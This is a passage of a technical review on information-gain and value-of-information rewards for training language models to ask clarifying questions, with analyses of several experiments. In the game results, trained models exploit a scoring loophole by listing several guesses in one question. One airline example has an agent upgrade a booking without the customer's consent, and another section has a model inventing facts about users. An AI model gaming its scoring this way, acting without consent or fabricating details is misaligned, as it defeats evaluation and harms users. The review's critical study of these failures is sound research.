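The argument assumes that replies arrive as often as the model expects. Suppose half the users want 2019, but the model gives that year a probability of only 0.1. Hesitant replies are then much more common, at 50 percent. The average entropy rises from 0.47 bits before the reply to 0.55 after it, so a reward for entropy reduction penalises the question by 0.08 bits on average. The question is still a good one, with an average likelihood gain of 0.91 bits. A language model can also update badly, for instance by giving too much weight to a misleading reply. Its uncertainty is then not guaranteed to fall on average, even if it started with the right probabilities.

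The same condition determines whether realised gains match expected gain on average. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) shows that they do if the hidden intents and the replies follow the probabilities that the scorer uses. The paper's method avoids some of the noise in realised gains by computing the expected gain over a fixed list of possible answers. A separate language model estimates how likely each reply would be for each answer.

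### Which rewards favour accurate probabilities

A score for probabilities is proper if a forecaster gets the highest average score by stating the probabilities that the evidence supports. The log-probability of the truth is proper. If the justified probabilities are p and the model states q, its average score is

$$\sum_i p_i \log q_i = -H(p) - \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The last sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so any exaggeration is penalized. The entropy of the model's stated belief depends only on q and is lowest when q puts all the probability on one intent, whether or not the evidence supports that.

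In the table's example, a model starts with a probability of 0.5 for each of two intents, then receives a reply that justifies 0.7 and 0.3. The table compares the model's average reward if it moves to those probabilities with its average reward if it jumps to 0.99 and 0.01.

| Reward | Moves to 0.7 and 0.3 | Moves to 0.99 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy reduction | 0.12 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Likelihood gain | 0.12 bits | −1.00 bits |
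| Likelihood gain, clipped at zero | 0.34 bits | 0.69 bits |
| Rise in the probability of the true intent | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Only the unclipped likelihood gain favours accurate beliefs. Clipping encourages exaggeration because it removes the penalty for being confidently wrong but keeps the reward for being confidently right. The plain difference in probability, which Chen and colleagues use after adjusting for length, also encourages exaggeration, because its largest penalties are too small. If the scorer is frozen, training cannot change how it forms beliefs, but an improper reward still favours questions that make the scorer overconfident. If the model scores itself, training can also shift how it forms beliefs.

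### How much information does success require?

The shift in the next action, which Kong and colleagues reward, is not a difference of potentials. They prove two theorems of another kind. According to the first, the average reward for a turn equals the mutual information between the reply O and the next action A, given the conversation H before the reply:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t] = I(O_t; A_{t+1} \mid H_t)$$

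Mutual information measures how much knowing the user's reply helps predict the model's action. It is zero if the model would act the same way whatever the user said.

The second theorem concerns a user with one of M equally likely intents. For the model to identify the intent with an error rate of at most δ, Kong and colleagues state that the total reward must on average satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \ge \ln M - h(\delta) - \delta \ln(M-1)$$

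where h(δ) is the entropy, in nats, of an event with probability δ. For eight intents and a 10 percent error rate, this gives 2.08 − 0.33 − 0.19, or about 1.56 nats. The proof starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits how often anyone can guess a hidden value with too little information about it. The model's actions must therefore contain at least 1.56 nats about the intent, and the only source of that information is the user's replies.

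Reaching the bound does not ensure success. Suppose a model learns which of eight intents the user has, but always acts on the next one in the list. It receives the full 2.08 nats of reward even though it acts on the wrong intent every time.

The proof also contains an error, so a model can sometimes succeed without meeting the bound. Suppose a model asks which year the user means, then asks about the currency whatever the reply, and then gives the right figure. The first reply has no effect on the next action, which is the currency question. If every user says "dollars", the second reply has no effect on the final answer either. Both turns therefore have zero mutual information, yet the model always succeeds. With two possible years, the theorem would require a total of 0.69 nats. In the proof, Kong and colleagues first count the influence of all the replies so far on each action, and then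 keep only the influence of the latest reply. The part they drop is never negative, and in this example it accounts for all the influence. The inequality is correct if that part is kept. The reward has the same flaw, since a question whose answer becomes useful only several turns later may get little credit.

The theorems also use the model's average behaviour over the possible replies as the baseline, whereas Kong and colleagues' program uses the model's behaviour after the fixed placeholder. Before the division by length, the program's average reward is the mutual information plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's average behaviour from its behaviour after the placeholder. Suppose a model gives its final answer 90 percent of the time whatever the user says, but only 30 percent of the time after the placeholder. The user's reply has no influence on the action, so the mutual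 information is zero, but the reward is still 0.79 nats.

Dividing by length has the opposite effect. A model that identifies one of eight intents perfectly and acts on it in four tokens would earn 2.08 nats in the theorem's terms but 0.52 after the division, well under the supposed minimum of 1.56. The training logs therefore cannot be used to check whether a model meets that minimum. Kong and colleagues' experiments provide evidence that does not depend on the theorem.

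### Information that changes the action

Two questions can be equally informative even though only one helps the user. Suppose the hidden intent in the tax example consists of the year (2018 or 2019) and the purpose of the figure (a slide or a spreadsheet), with all four combinations equally likely. Asking about either gains 1 bit, but only the year determines which figure is right. If a right figure has a value of 1 and a wrong one 0, asking about the year raises the expected value from 0.5 to 1, while asking about the purpose leaves it at 0.5.

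Decision theorists call this improvement the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, define it for an assistant that chooses between asking and acting. If U(i, d) is the value of action d to a user with intent i, the best the assistant can expect with belief b is

$$V(b) = \max_d \sum_i b(i)\,U(i,d)$$

and the value of question q is

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_a P(a \mid q)\,V(b_a) - V(b)$$

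where b_a is the belief after reply a. The assistant subtracts the cost of bothering the user and asks only if something is left. Unlike information gain, this takes the stakes into account. In Dong and colleagues' tests, naming the right animal in a guessing game is worth 1 and a correct medical diagnosis is worth 10. A question that raises the chance of being right from 60 to 80 percent is worth 0.2 in the game and 2 in the clinic. If asking cost 0.5, it would make sense only in the clinic, although the belief changes equally in both.

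Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, applied a related quantity, the expected value of perfect information, to requests for technical help. One Ubuntu user wanted help configuring environment variables. Asking which version of Ubuntu they have is sensible because the answer affects the advice. Asking for the make of their wifi card would also produce new information, but it isn't needed to solve the problem. Rao and Daumé score a question by multiplying the probability of each possible answer by the usefulness of the request with that answer included, then adding up the results. They do not subtract the usefulness of the original request, but this doesn't affect the ranking because that value is the same for every question. They had to train a neural network to estimate usefulness, using about 77,000 posts with their questions and answers.

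Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, add that actions can also be informative. If the user can easily correct a wrong answer, answering may be as good a way to learn what the user wants as asking, and it sometimes finishes the task at once. A reward for information gain from questions leaves out this option.

Value of information also has a weakness when an assistant looks only one question ahead. Suppose the right figure depends on both the year and the division of the company, with two equally likely options for each. A right figure is worth 1, a wrong one −1, and declining to answer 0. Without asking anything, the assistant would be right a quarter of the time, so it should decline. After learning the year, it would be right half the time, so answering would still be worth no more than declining. The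 question about the year therefore has a value of zero, and if asking carries any penalty, the assistant declines without asking. But the two questions together are worth 1. Information gain rewards each question with 1 bit, so it encourages the assistant to ask the first one.

### Why the best single question can be a poor start

Choosing the most informative question each time doesn't always produce the best sequence, even though the expected gains from successive questions add up to the expected gain of the whole sequence, because each question affects which ones can usefully follow. Suppose 15 out of 39 users have the first of five possible intents, and 7, 6, 6 and 5 have the others. The model asks a user yes-or-no questions until only one intent remains possible.

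| | Most even split each time | Planned sequence |
|---|---|---|
| First question separates | 15 and 5 from 7, 6 and 6 | 15 from 7, 6, 6 and 5 |
| Expected gain of the first question | 0.9995 bits | 0.961 bits |
| Questions for all 39 users | 90 | 87 |
| Average per user | 2.31 | 2.23 |

The slightly less informative opening leaves a group that the later questions can divide more evenly, but the saving is only about 3 percent. Undiscounted information gain doesn't reward even that saving, because both sequences end in certainty and earn the same total. Favouring the shorter sequence requires something else, such as a penalty for each turn or a limit on the number of turns.

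The loss can be much larger when one question makes a later one more informative. Suppose a customer with eight bookings wants to change one, and the agent may ask two questions. Asking the customer to open the confirmation email doesn't reveal which booking they mean, but the agent can then ask for the reference number, which gains all 3 bits. An agent that picks the most informative question each time would instead start with a yes-or-no question that splits the bookings evenly. Two such questions gain 2 bits and leave two possible bookings.

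Training has the same problem if each turn receives credit only for its own gain. *CIGPO* assigns credit this way, without adding discounted gains from later turns. Auzina and colleagues compare rewards turn by turn and add the final outcome to each one, but not the information gained by later questions. A question that only makes later questions more informative would earn no information reward in either method.

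Researchers have tried several ways to look further ahead. Kriz and colleagues credit a question with its own expected gain plus the discounted gains from the next few questions:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k}$$

With K = 1, this is the ordinary one-step reward. With K = 2 and no discounting, the request to open the email would earn 3 bits and the first yes-or-no question would earn 2. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) counts information gain only for the first question but the outcome over three turns. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* adds an estimate of what can still follow from the state a question leads to. If a question produces nothing new, its reward is the average of these estimates at the point where the model asked it, minus a penalty for the wasted turn.

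## Training experiments in guessing games

A game is the easiest place to test whether an information reward improves a model's questions. Most researchers choose Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of something and the other has up to twenty yes-or-no questions to find out what it is. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) calls the game ideal for testing how models ask questions over several turns, even though it looks like a toy.

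The game removes most of the measurement problems. The hidden word is the whole intent, so it is clear what to score, and the replies are so short that a program can consider every possible one. Suppose four equally likely animals remain and the model asks, "Is it dangerous?" The other player would say yes 90 percent of the time for two of them and 10 percent of the time for the other two. Yes and no are equally likely, so the answer would provide 1 bit of information if replies were reliable. But even if the model knew the animal, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the reply would remain, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. With reliable replies, twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million targets, and eight well-chosen ones are enough for 200 animals.

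### Rewarding belief in the hidden word

Auzina and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with a method they call ΔBelief-RL. They started with the 10,000 most common English nouns, removed unsuitable ones, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash play 32 games with each of the rest. After they dropped the words that Gemini never guessed, 4,678 were left. They used 341 of these for example games, 1,000 for reinforcement learning, 198 for validation and 433 for the final test. (An appendix gives 238 and 487 for the last two.) They gave the hidden word to a larger model, Qwen3-14B, which answered the questions.

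Before training, the 1.7B model never found the word and the 4B model found it in 5 percent of games. Because an outcome reward has nothing to reinforce when a model never wins, Auzina and colleagues first trained both models to imitate 562 of Gemini's shortest winning games, which raised their success rates to 10 and 13 percent, respectively.

A reward based on the model's own belief also requires that belief to respond to evidence. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents*, an earlier workshop paper, found that Qwen3 models struggled to update their beliefs in this game even when the questions were good, and that fine-tuning taught them to do so. Auzina and colleagues checked whether their own models updated correctly by having them read games played by DeepSeek-V3.2. The probability the models gave to the hidden word rose as the replies came in, and it rose more in games that DeepSeek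 won.

If b_t is the probability that the model gives to the hidden word after turn t, the reward for that turn is

$$r_t = r_{\text{outcome}} + 0.1\,\max(\log b_t - \log b_{t-1},\, 0) + r_{\text{penalty}}$$

A win adds 2 points to every turn of the game. The penalties are 0.05 for each turn, 1 for a repeated question and 5 for an invalid one. Auzina and colleagues multiplied the change in log-probability by 0.1, a weight they chose after testing several values. The changes ranged from about −22 to 24, so a single question could earn up to about 2.4 points, more than the reward for winning.

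They also changed how GRPO assigns credit. The model plays sixteen games with the same word, and the training program compares each question with those asked on the same turn in the other games. A good question can therefore earn credit even in a lost game. The comparison is rough because the games have different histories by the third turn. A question asked when almost nothing is known about the word can earn more credit than an equally sensible one asked when the word is nearly certain.

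### Results in the game

The comparison method was StarPO, a version of ordinary multi-turn GRPO that gives every turn in a game the same advantage. It used the same outcome reward and penalties. Each model played each test word eight times.

| Model | Measure | Imitation only | Ordinary GRPO | ΔBelief-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Games won | 10.0% | 16.5% | 24.8% |
| 1.7B | Words found at least once in eight games | 32.0% | 45.7% | 53.1% |
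| 4B | Games won | 13.3% | 24.4% | 33.7% |
| 4B | Words found at least once in eight games | 36.9% | 59.1% | 64.0% |

The success rates varied by only about one percentage point between the eight rounds, so luck in the test games doesn't explain the differences of eight and nine points. But this spread doesn't show how much the results would change if the training were repeated. ΔBelief-RL also both adds the belief reward and assigns credit turn by turn, so some of the improvement could come from the turn-by-turn credit alone. For example, a penalty for repeating a question is more effective if it applies to the repeated question rather than the whole game.

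During training, repeated questions and game length fell faster for the ΔBelief models than for the ordinary GRPO models. At 4B, the probability the ΔBelief model assigned to the hidden word also rose more over a game than it did for the other models. Auzina and colleagues saw no such difference at 1.7B, although the ΔBelief model's success rate was eight points higher. The smaller model evidently improved in some way that this measure of belief doesn't capture.

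One possible explanation is a loophole in the rules, which counted a game as won as soon as a question mentioned the hidden word, even as an example. The trained models learned to exploit this. In a game where the word was "honeycrisp", the 4B model asked whether the plant was "a type of leafy vegetable, such as lettuce, spinach, cabbage, or tomato", which tests a category and makes four guesses at once. Auzina and colleagues call this the optimal policy for their environment. Models trained with ordinary GRPO could have learned the same trick, so the comparison is fair, but some of the difference may reflect skill at listing examples. The loophole matters more for the comparison with much larger models that had no training in the game. DeepSeek-V3.2 won 14 percent of its games and Qwen3-235B won 9 percent, but neither was told that an example would count as a guess.

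The honeycrisp game also shows that the model was far from playing well. The model learned that the fruit was an apple, a pear or an orange, then asked its next four questions about bananas, grapes, peaches and pineapples. It won on its nineteenth question by naming three kinds of apple.

In another test, Auzina and colleagues sampled eight questions at each turn, got the reply to each, and kept the question that most increased the probability of the hidden word. This raised the success rate of all three models they tried. They take this as evidence that the reward is a good guide to useful questions, and note that the method cannot be used in a real game because it requires knowing the hidden word. This requirement also weakens the evidence. If eight words remain and each of the eight questions guesses a different one, the procedure always picks the correct guess, so the model wins at once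 without having asked a better question.

The 4B model trained with ΔBelief-RL extended its lead over ordinary GRPO to 26 points when it could ask 50 questions instead of 20. It also kept most of its success when other models answered the questions, with success rates of 31 percent with Qwen3-235B and 38 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2.

### Transfer to other conversations

Auzina and colleagues then tested the same models on other tasks without further training. In Guess My City, the user can reply in full sentences, and the researchers checked that the model asked one question at a time and guessed only one city. ΔBelief-RL beat ordinary GRPO by 3.6 points at 1.7B parameters and 12.6 at 4B, so its advantage does not depend entirely on the loophole. In a murder mystery task, it led by 24.5 and 28.5 points, but the test had only 50 cases, with at most five suspects each.

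The customer service task is closer to what clarifying questions are for. The model sees a vague complaint and has to find the solution, which only the simulated customer knows. Over 200 complaints, ΔBelief-RL led by 5.1 points with the 1.7B model and 11.1 with the 4B model. In one example, a car vibrates when idling because of a worn engine mount. The ΔBelief model asked about the engine, oil, spark plugs and fuel system, and found the fault with its tenth question. The ordinary GRPO model spent nearly all of its twenty questions guessing the car's make and model, which were irrelevant to the repair. The simulated customer made this worse by saying at different points that the car was a Honda, a Toyota Corolla and a Toyota Camry.

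In the personalisation test, the model could ask a user about their preferences before answering a request, and another language model scored the answer from 1 to 10. ΔBelief-RL improved the scores by up to 15 percent. When a taxidermist with an irregular income wanted help with a budget, the ΔBelief model asked about his income and expenses, his goals, and how much he could save. The ordinary GRPO model still asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the request was related to retirement. Both models had practised only on guessing words, but the one trained with the belief reward asked better questions. However, language models also played the customers and the taxidermist.

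### Scoring questions against a fixed list

In ΔBelief-RL, the model being trained supplies the probabilities that determine its reward. Kriz and colleagues instead used GPT-5 for this, in a method they call AR-BED. For each question, GPT-5 estimates how likely each of the replies "yes", "no" and "maybe" is for each of 200 animals. The program starts with all the animals equally likely, updates their probabilities after each reply, and computes the expected gain of the next question. The list of animals and GPT-5's estimates stay fixed throughout training.

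The researchers trained Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model. GPT-5 first played 250 games in which the hidden animal was one of the 100 on the list. The researchers took up to five positions from each game, for a total of 1,200 starting positions. Gemma made eight attempts from each position, each time writing out its reasoning and asking a question. GRPO reinforced both the reasoning and the question when the question's expected gain was above average. Gemma received no reward for naming the animal.

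Reasoning before asking helped only after the model was trained to do it. Kriz and colleagues tested four categories: animals, plants, celebrities and countries. In all four, the untrained model solved fewer games when it reasoned before asking than when it didn't. A version trained to ask without reasoning improved on animals but did worse than the untrained model on plants. The version trained with reasoning had the highest success rate of these versions in every category, and in most categories it also beat a method that searches for a good question during the game. The other three categories are a fairer test than animals, because the test animals, though never hidden targets in training, were on the list of 200, so the reward had already favoured questions that separate them.

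A model can gather a lot of information and still lose the game. The trained model gained an average of 0.33 nats per question but named the animal in only 43 percent of its games. The list of 200 animals contains 5.3 nats of uncertainty, so the model can gain at most 0.26 nats per question in a game that lasts all twenty questions. Its average is higher because some games were shorter. To win, the model has to come up with the right animal as well as rule out others, and the reward didn't train it to guess.

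*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* treats gathering information and knowing when to guess as separate skills. Its method, ASIG, rewards both expected gain and correct guesses. Because the model rarely guessed at first, the researchers used only the reward for correct guesses in the first twenty of forty training rounds. ASIG more than doubled a 7B model's success rate, but raised a 14B model's by only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. The researchers did not separate the effects of the two rewards, so much of the 7B model's improvement may come from learning to guess.

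### Expected against realised gain

Kriz and colleagues also tested whether averaging over all possible replies helps. They trained a second model with the realised gain from the actual reply and kept the rest of the training the same.

| Category | Expected gain: games solved | Realised gain: games solved |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 43.3% | 34.0% |
| Celebrities | 17.3% | 23.3% |

Expected gain also did better on plants and countries. This fits the theory that averaging makes the reward less noisy, but the evidence is weak. Each percentage comes from 150 games. If those games are independent, expected gain's 9.3-point lead on animals has a standard error of about 5.6 points, and its 6-point deficit on celebrities has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Kriz and colleagues ran the evaluations three times but did not repeat the training.

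The two rewards also differed by more than noise, because only 100 of the 200 listed animals were ever targets. Suppose half the list were birds but none of the targets were. The reply to "Is it a bird?" would always be "no", so the question would not distinguish any target from another. Realised gain would still give 1 bit every time, because "no" would be the right reply for half the list. Expected gain would also give 1 bit, because the question splits the list in half. The rewards can differ on average when a question divides the targets and the list in different proportions. Kriz and colleagues show that the average realised gain is then the information about the actual targets plus a bonus for replies that are more common among the targets than in the list. The bonus is small if the 100 targets resemble the whole list.

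### When the list is wrong

A more serious problem arises when the list leaves out things the user might mean. Kriz and colleagues trained one model with a list of 100 varied animals and another with a list of 100 mammals, then asked both to guess animals of any kind. With the second list, "Is it a mammal?" gets no reward because the answer is always yes, even though it is one of the best opening questions in a real game.

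The model trained on varied animals solved 41.3 percent of its games, while the one trained only on mammals solved 16.7 percent. The mammal-trained model did worse than the untrained model on other animals, and worse than the model trained on varied animals even on mammals. Its average gain per question was lower in the other three categories too. The researchers restricted both the list and the training targets, so they cannot tell which restriction did more harm.

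MacKay warned about this failure, in which the right hypothesis is missing from the set. The training program could not detect it, since every reward was correct for a world that contained only mammals. A longer list can help even when the added items are of the same kind as those already listed. Going from 100 varied animals to 200 barely changed the results on animals but raised success on plants from 28.0 to 40.7 percent.

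### Learning to look ahead

An information reward can undervalue a question whose only benefit is making later questions more useful. To test whether counting later gains fixes this, Kriz and colleagues built a small diagnostic game with 32 diseases and 25 tests. In each game, only eight of the tests reveal anything about the disease. One further test shows which eight, but gives no information about the disease itself. Running it is like asking a customer to open a confirmation email before asking for the booking number.

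They trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, once with rewards for the next test only and once with rewards for the next two. The table shows how often the correct disease was the most probable one, given the test results.

| Tests taken | Reward covers one test | Reward covers two tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 21.9% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 30.2% | 75.0% |

The second model learned to start with the test that revealed nothing about the disease. After one test it was behind, guessing no better than chance, but after five it was far ahead. Kriz and colleagues trained each model only once, but the difference is what the theory predicts.

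In ordinary Twenty Questions, looking ahead helped much less. Counting the gains from two questions instead of one increased the information gathered over the next three questions by about 0.012 nats per question, compared with a typical gain of 0.33. Counting three questions increased it by slightly less, 0.008 nats. The game has few questions that are useless in themselves but make later ones much better, so it is a poor test of whether a model can learn to ask them.

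### From guessing animals to diagnosing patients

MediQ is a test in which a model questions a simulated patient before choosing one of four answers to a medical question. Kriz and colleagues report that AR-BED improved results on it. They trained a new model for this test rather than reusing the one that had learned to guess animals. They trained it on three guessing games about diseases in dermatology, neurology and gastroenterology, each with a list of 50 diseases taken from MediQ's answer options.

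In the test, the model asked five questions. GPT-5 played the patient, and a separate copy of GPT-5 chose the diagnosis based on the conversation. The main results cover 95 dermatology cases whose diagnoses were not on the training list and 92 cases from specialties outside the three used in training. The table gives the results with their standard errors.

| Cases | Measure | Untrained model | AR-BED |
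|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology | Correct diagnoses | 90.5 ± 3.0% | 94.7 ± 2.3% |
| Dermatology | Probability given to the correct answer | 76.0 ± 2.2% | 79.2 ± 1.9% |
| Other specialties | Correct diagnoses | 84.8 ± 3.8% | 90.2 ± 3.1% |
| Other specialties | Probability given to the correct answer | 72.8 ± 2.8% | 78.1 ± 2.4% |

Accuracy improved by four correct diagnoses in dermatology and five in the other specialties. These gains are small, and the standard errors do not include the variation between training runs. But all four measures improved, and the gain in the other specialties suggests that the model learned more than how to distinguish the diseases on its lists. GPT-5 made every diagnosis, so the improvement must have come from the questions.

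ASIG tests transfer from ordinary guessing games more strictly, because its models had no medical training and had to decide for themselves when to stop asking and what to answer. The 7B model's accuracy on MediQ rose from 46.7 to 47.6 percent, and the 14B model's from 54.1 to 54.2. The 7B model gave fewer wrong answers, but the 14B model gave slightly more. Training on guessing games about 20 everyday categories, such as musical instruments, cities and vehicles, therefore improved diagnosis very little. Kriz and colleagues' better results may come from training on medical games, from training the reasoning, or from leaving the diagnosis to GPT-5.

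### What the games leave out

The games are good evidence that small models can learn to divide up a set of possibilities. AR-BED is the clearest case, because it improved success without any reward for winning, and in categories not used in training. But Twenty Questions suits an information reward unusually well, since information about the hidden word is almost all the player needs. In the tax example, a question about the purpose of the figure was as informative as one about the year, but didn't help the model find the right number. The hidden target in a guessing game has no such irrelevant details, so these experiments can't show whether an information reward would lead a model to ask questions that don't help with its task.

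Twenty Questions also does not test whether a model knows when to ask, because every game starts with an unknown target and asking is always the right way to begin. Li and colleagues forced a model to ask about every request, including the clear ones. Always asking would not have hurt that model's performance in Twenty Questions.

The games also assume that the other player answers truthfully and consistently. Even simulated players don't always do so. When the word was "honeycrisp", Auzina and colleagues' simulated player confirmed in one game that it was a red apple and denied it in another. *GuessingGame* (2025) describes replies that are correct but misleading. If an object only just fits in someone's hands, a "yes" to "Can it be held in your hands?" may suggest something much smaller. Some questions have no clear answer for certain targets, and *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026)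 measures how much of the remaining probability belongs to such targets. AR-BED allows for some of this with its "maybe" reply. A real user may also misunderstand the question, or not yet have decided what they want.

A question can split the possibilities evenly and still be strange. The prompts in *Game of Thought* (2026) include one that asks the model for questions that divide the items in half, and another that tells it to avoid unnatural questions, such as how many words an item's name has. That question may work as well as any other in a game, but a user who wants help with a tax table would find it baffling and might not know the answer.

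Finally, most requests involve several preferences rather than a single hidden word, so an assistant can get some right and others wrong. Someone planning a trip, for example, may care about the dates, the price and the hotel. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains a model on requests of this kind, rewarding it for how much of the user's intent its final response recovers. One version of the simulated user answers a fixed number of rounds of questions, as a player does in Twenty Questions. Another is impatient and stops answering at a point the model doesn't know, which the researchers expected would favour asking the most valuable questions first.

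## Experiments that reward the likelihood of a hidden goal or correct answer

Outside guessing games, researchers can rarely list everything a user might want, but they can compute likelihood gain from a written description of what one simulated user wants.

### Keeping the best of ten conversations

An early version of this idea scored whole conversations. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trained Mistral-7B on everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, from simulated users with detailed personas. One was an astrophysicist at a research station in the Andes. GPT-4 was shown the persona and wrote a gold response tailored to that user. Mistral had to ask the user questions because it could not see the persona.

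For each pairing of a request and a persona, Mistral held ten conversations with one to three questions each. The training program kept the conversation that made the gold response most probable according to the original Mistral. Andukuri and colleagues then fine-tuned the original model on the questions in these conversations and on answers the model itself wrote after them. They repeated the process with the improved model.

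After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's final answers to the original model's in 72 percent of about 300 comparisons. Better questions explain only part of this preference. When the original model wrote both answers, one based on the trained model's conversation and one based on its own, GPT-4 preferred the first only 57 percent of the time. After a third round of training, GPT-4 showed no preference in this test. Andukuri and colleagues think the original model had not learned to use the information the questions elicited.

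The answers in the training data mattered a great deal. When trained only on questions, the model lost the ability to answer and kept asking. When trained on GPT-4's gold responses, it made up facts about the user, because those responses used persona details that had never come up in the conversation.

Choosing among whole conversations assigns credit crudely. If one of three questions is excellent, the model learns to imitate all three. It learns nothing from the nine rejected conversations, and because the researchers fixed the number of questions in advance, it doesn't learn when to ask. A reward for each turn can distinguish the good question from the others and discourage the bad ones. *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization* (Wang et al., 2026) uses such rewards for agents that search for information over several turns. It rewards each turn for raising the model's own probability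 of the correct answer, adds an outcome reward, and reports higher accuracy with less training data than other methods.

### A clarifier with no reward for finishing the task

Deng and colleagues left out the outcome reward altogether. They kept the agent fixed and trained a separate model, the clarifier, to help it with the shop and airline tasks in τ-bench. After each of the agent's tool calls, the clarifier reads the conversation and either writes "NO" or asks the customer one question.

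Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier, Qwen3-1.7B, on 500 retail conversations, which they cut into 2,676 decision points. At each point the clarifier made eight attempts, and a simulated customer with strict instructions answered any questions. The reward was the length-adjusted gain in the likelihood of the customer's written goal, and an attempt that asked nothing scored zero. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Like GRPO, it compares the attempts in a group with one another.

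In one example, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for grey leather ones in size 10 and pay with a particular gift card. Before the clarifier asks anything, the average log-probability of each token in the goal is −3.26. If it asks the customer to confirm the exchange, the average falls to −3.32, and the reward is −0.05. If it asks how the customer wants to pay, the reply contains the gift card number, the average rises to −2.62, and the reward is 0.65. The reward therefore favors staying silent over asking a useless question, even though it includes no explicit penalty for bothering the customer.

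The reward depends on how hard the missing detail is to guess, not on how much it matters. An unpredictable seven-digit card number contains about 23 bits of information, while a choice between two colours contains at most 1 bit. A question about the card can earn far more than a question about the colour, although a mistake about either would spoil the order.

Deng and colleagues tested the clarifier with five agents on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the two domains.

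| Agent | No clarifier | Untrained 8B clarifier | Trained 1.7B clarifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.4 | 11.9 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.7 | 15.9 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3 | 39.6 | 39.7 |
| GLM-4-32B | 15.0 | 13.5 | 16.5 |
| Average, as reported | 23.6 | 23.0 | 27.3 |

The five results in the last column average 27.0, so the improvement over no clarifier is 3.4 points, not the reported 3.7. With the Qwen3-8B agent, training cut the clarifier's questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task, while success rose from 14.9 to 17.8 percent.

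These gains come from very few tasks. On retail, the average improvement was 1.4 points, or fewer than two tasks per agent, and three of the five agents completed only one more task with the clarifier. On airline, the improvement was 5.4 points, or about three tasks per agent. Deng and colleagues' average gives the two domains equal weight, so an airline task counts more than twice as much as a retail task. If every task counted equally, the improvement would be about 2.6 points. Success rose for all five agents in both domains, but these ten comparisons share the same tasks and the same trained clarifier, so they are much weaker evidence than ten independent experiments.

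In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, another group (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reimplemented the method with a Qwen3-8B agent. Success rose from 17.4 to 22.9 percent, which supports the claim that the clarifier helps. Ask-before-Plan, an older method that doesn't use this reward, did about as well in the same tests, at 23.6 percent.

Better questions could not have helped the Qwen3-8B agent much more. When Deng and colleagues had the customer state the whole goal in the first message, the agent still completed only 18 percent of the tasks. Most of its failures therefore had other causes, such as calling the wrong tool. On airline tasks, the agent did slightly better with the clarifier than with the full goal, 17.3 percent against 16 percent. They take this as evidence that agents do better when they receive information gradually, but the difference is less than one task.

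A good question can also come too late. In one airline conversation, the customer wanted a cabin upgrade for "up to $600", a limit that could have applied to the upgrade alone or to the whole trip. The clarifier asked which, but it runs only after a tool call, and the agent had already made the upgrade without the customer's explicit consent. The final booking looked right, but the agent had broken the airline's rules.

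#### How many questions to allow

Deng and colleagues also varied the maximum number of questions per task. The agent completed about 15 percent of the tasks when it could ask no questions. A limit of two saved a few steps but did not improve the success rate. The success rate rose as the limit increased from 6 to 16, peaking at a little over 21 percent. Higher limits did not improve it further, and success on airline tasks declined.

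Deng and colleagues conclude that too many questions clutter the conversation and distract the agent. That is plausible, but the results from the experiment with question limits are hard to reconcile with the main test, where the clarifier asked only 1.3 questions per task without any limit. At that rate, a limit of 16 would almost never take effect. The experiment with limits used what they call forced sampling, which may have made the clarifier ask more often. On a test this small, a difference of three or four points is only a handful of tasks.

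#### Does subtracting the earlier probability matter?

Deng and colleagues trained another clarifier whose reward was the goal's log-probability after the reply, without subtracting the log-probability before the question. Its success rate fell to 12.8 percent, below the untrained clarifier's 14.9 percent, and it asked 2.4 questions per task. They conclude that the subtraction is essential.

The arithmetic of group comparison makes this result puzzling. All eight attempts start from the same conversation and have the same goal, so the training program subtracts the same number from each. It then subtracts the group's average, which removes that number again. The sneaker example illustrates this:

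| Attempt | With subtraction | Without subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Asks how the customer will pay | 0.65 | −2.62 |
| Asks the customer to confirm | −0.05 | −3.32 |
| Asks nothing, scored on the unchanged conversation | 0 | −3.26 |

Every number in the last column is lower by 3.26, so the differences between the attempts are the same and GRPO or DAPO would make the same update. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* describes the same effect for its own reward, where what the model can recover from the request alone is a constant and comparison within the group removes the credit for details that any attempt could have guessed. The effect also applies to Andukuri and colleagues' method, because subtracting the same number from all ten conversations about one request doesn't change which is best.

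The subtraction could matter only through the attempts that ask nothing. The full reward gives these attempts zero because the model's belief has not changed. The corresponding score in the ablation is the log-probability before the question, as in the table, and with that score the two clarifiers should differ only by chance. If the program instead kept giving these attempts zero, they would beat every question, since the log-probability of a long goal is always well below zero, and the clarifier would have learned never to ask. If it left them out of the comparison or penalised them, the clarifier would have had no incentive to ask nothing, which would fit the rise from 1.3 questions to 2.4.

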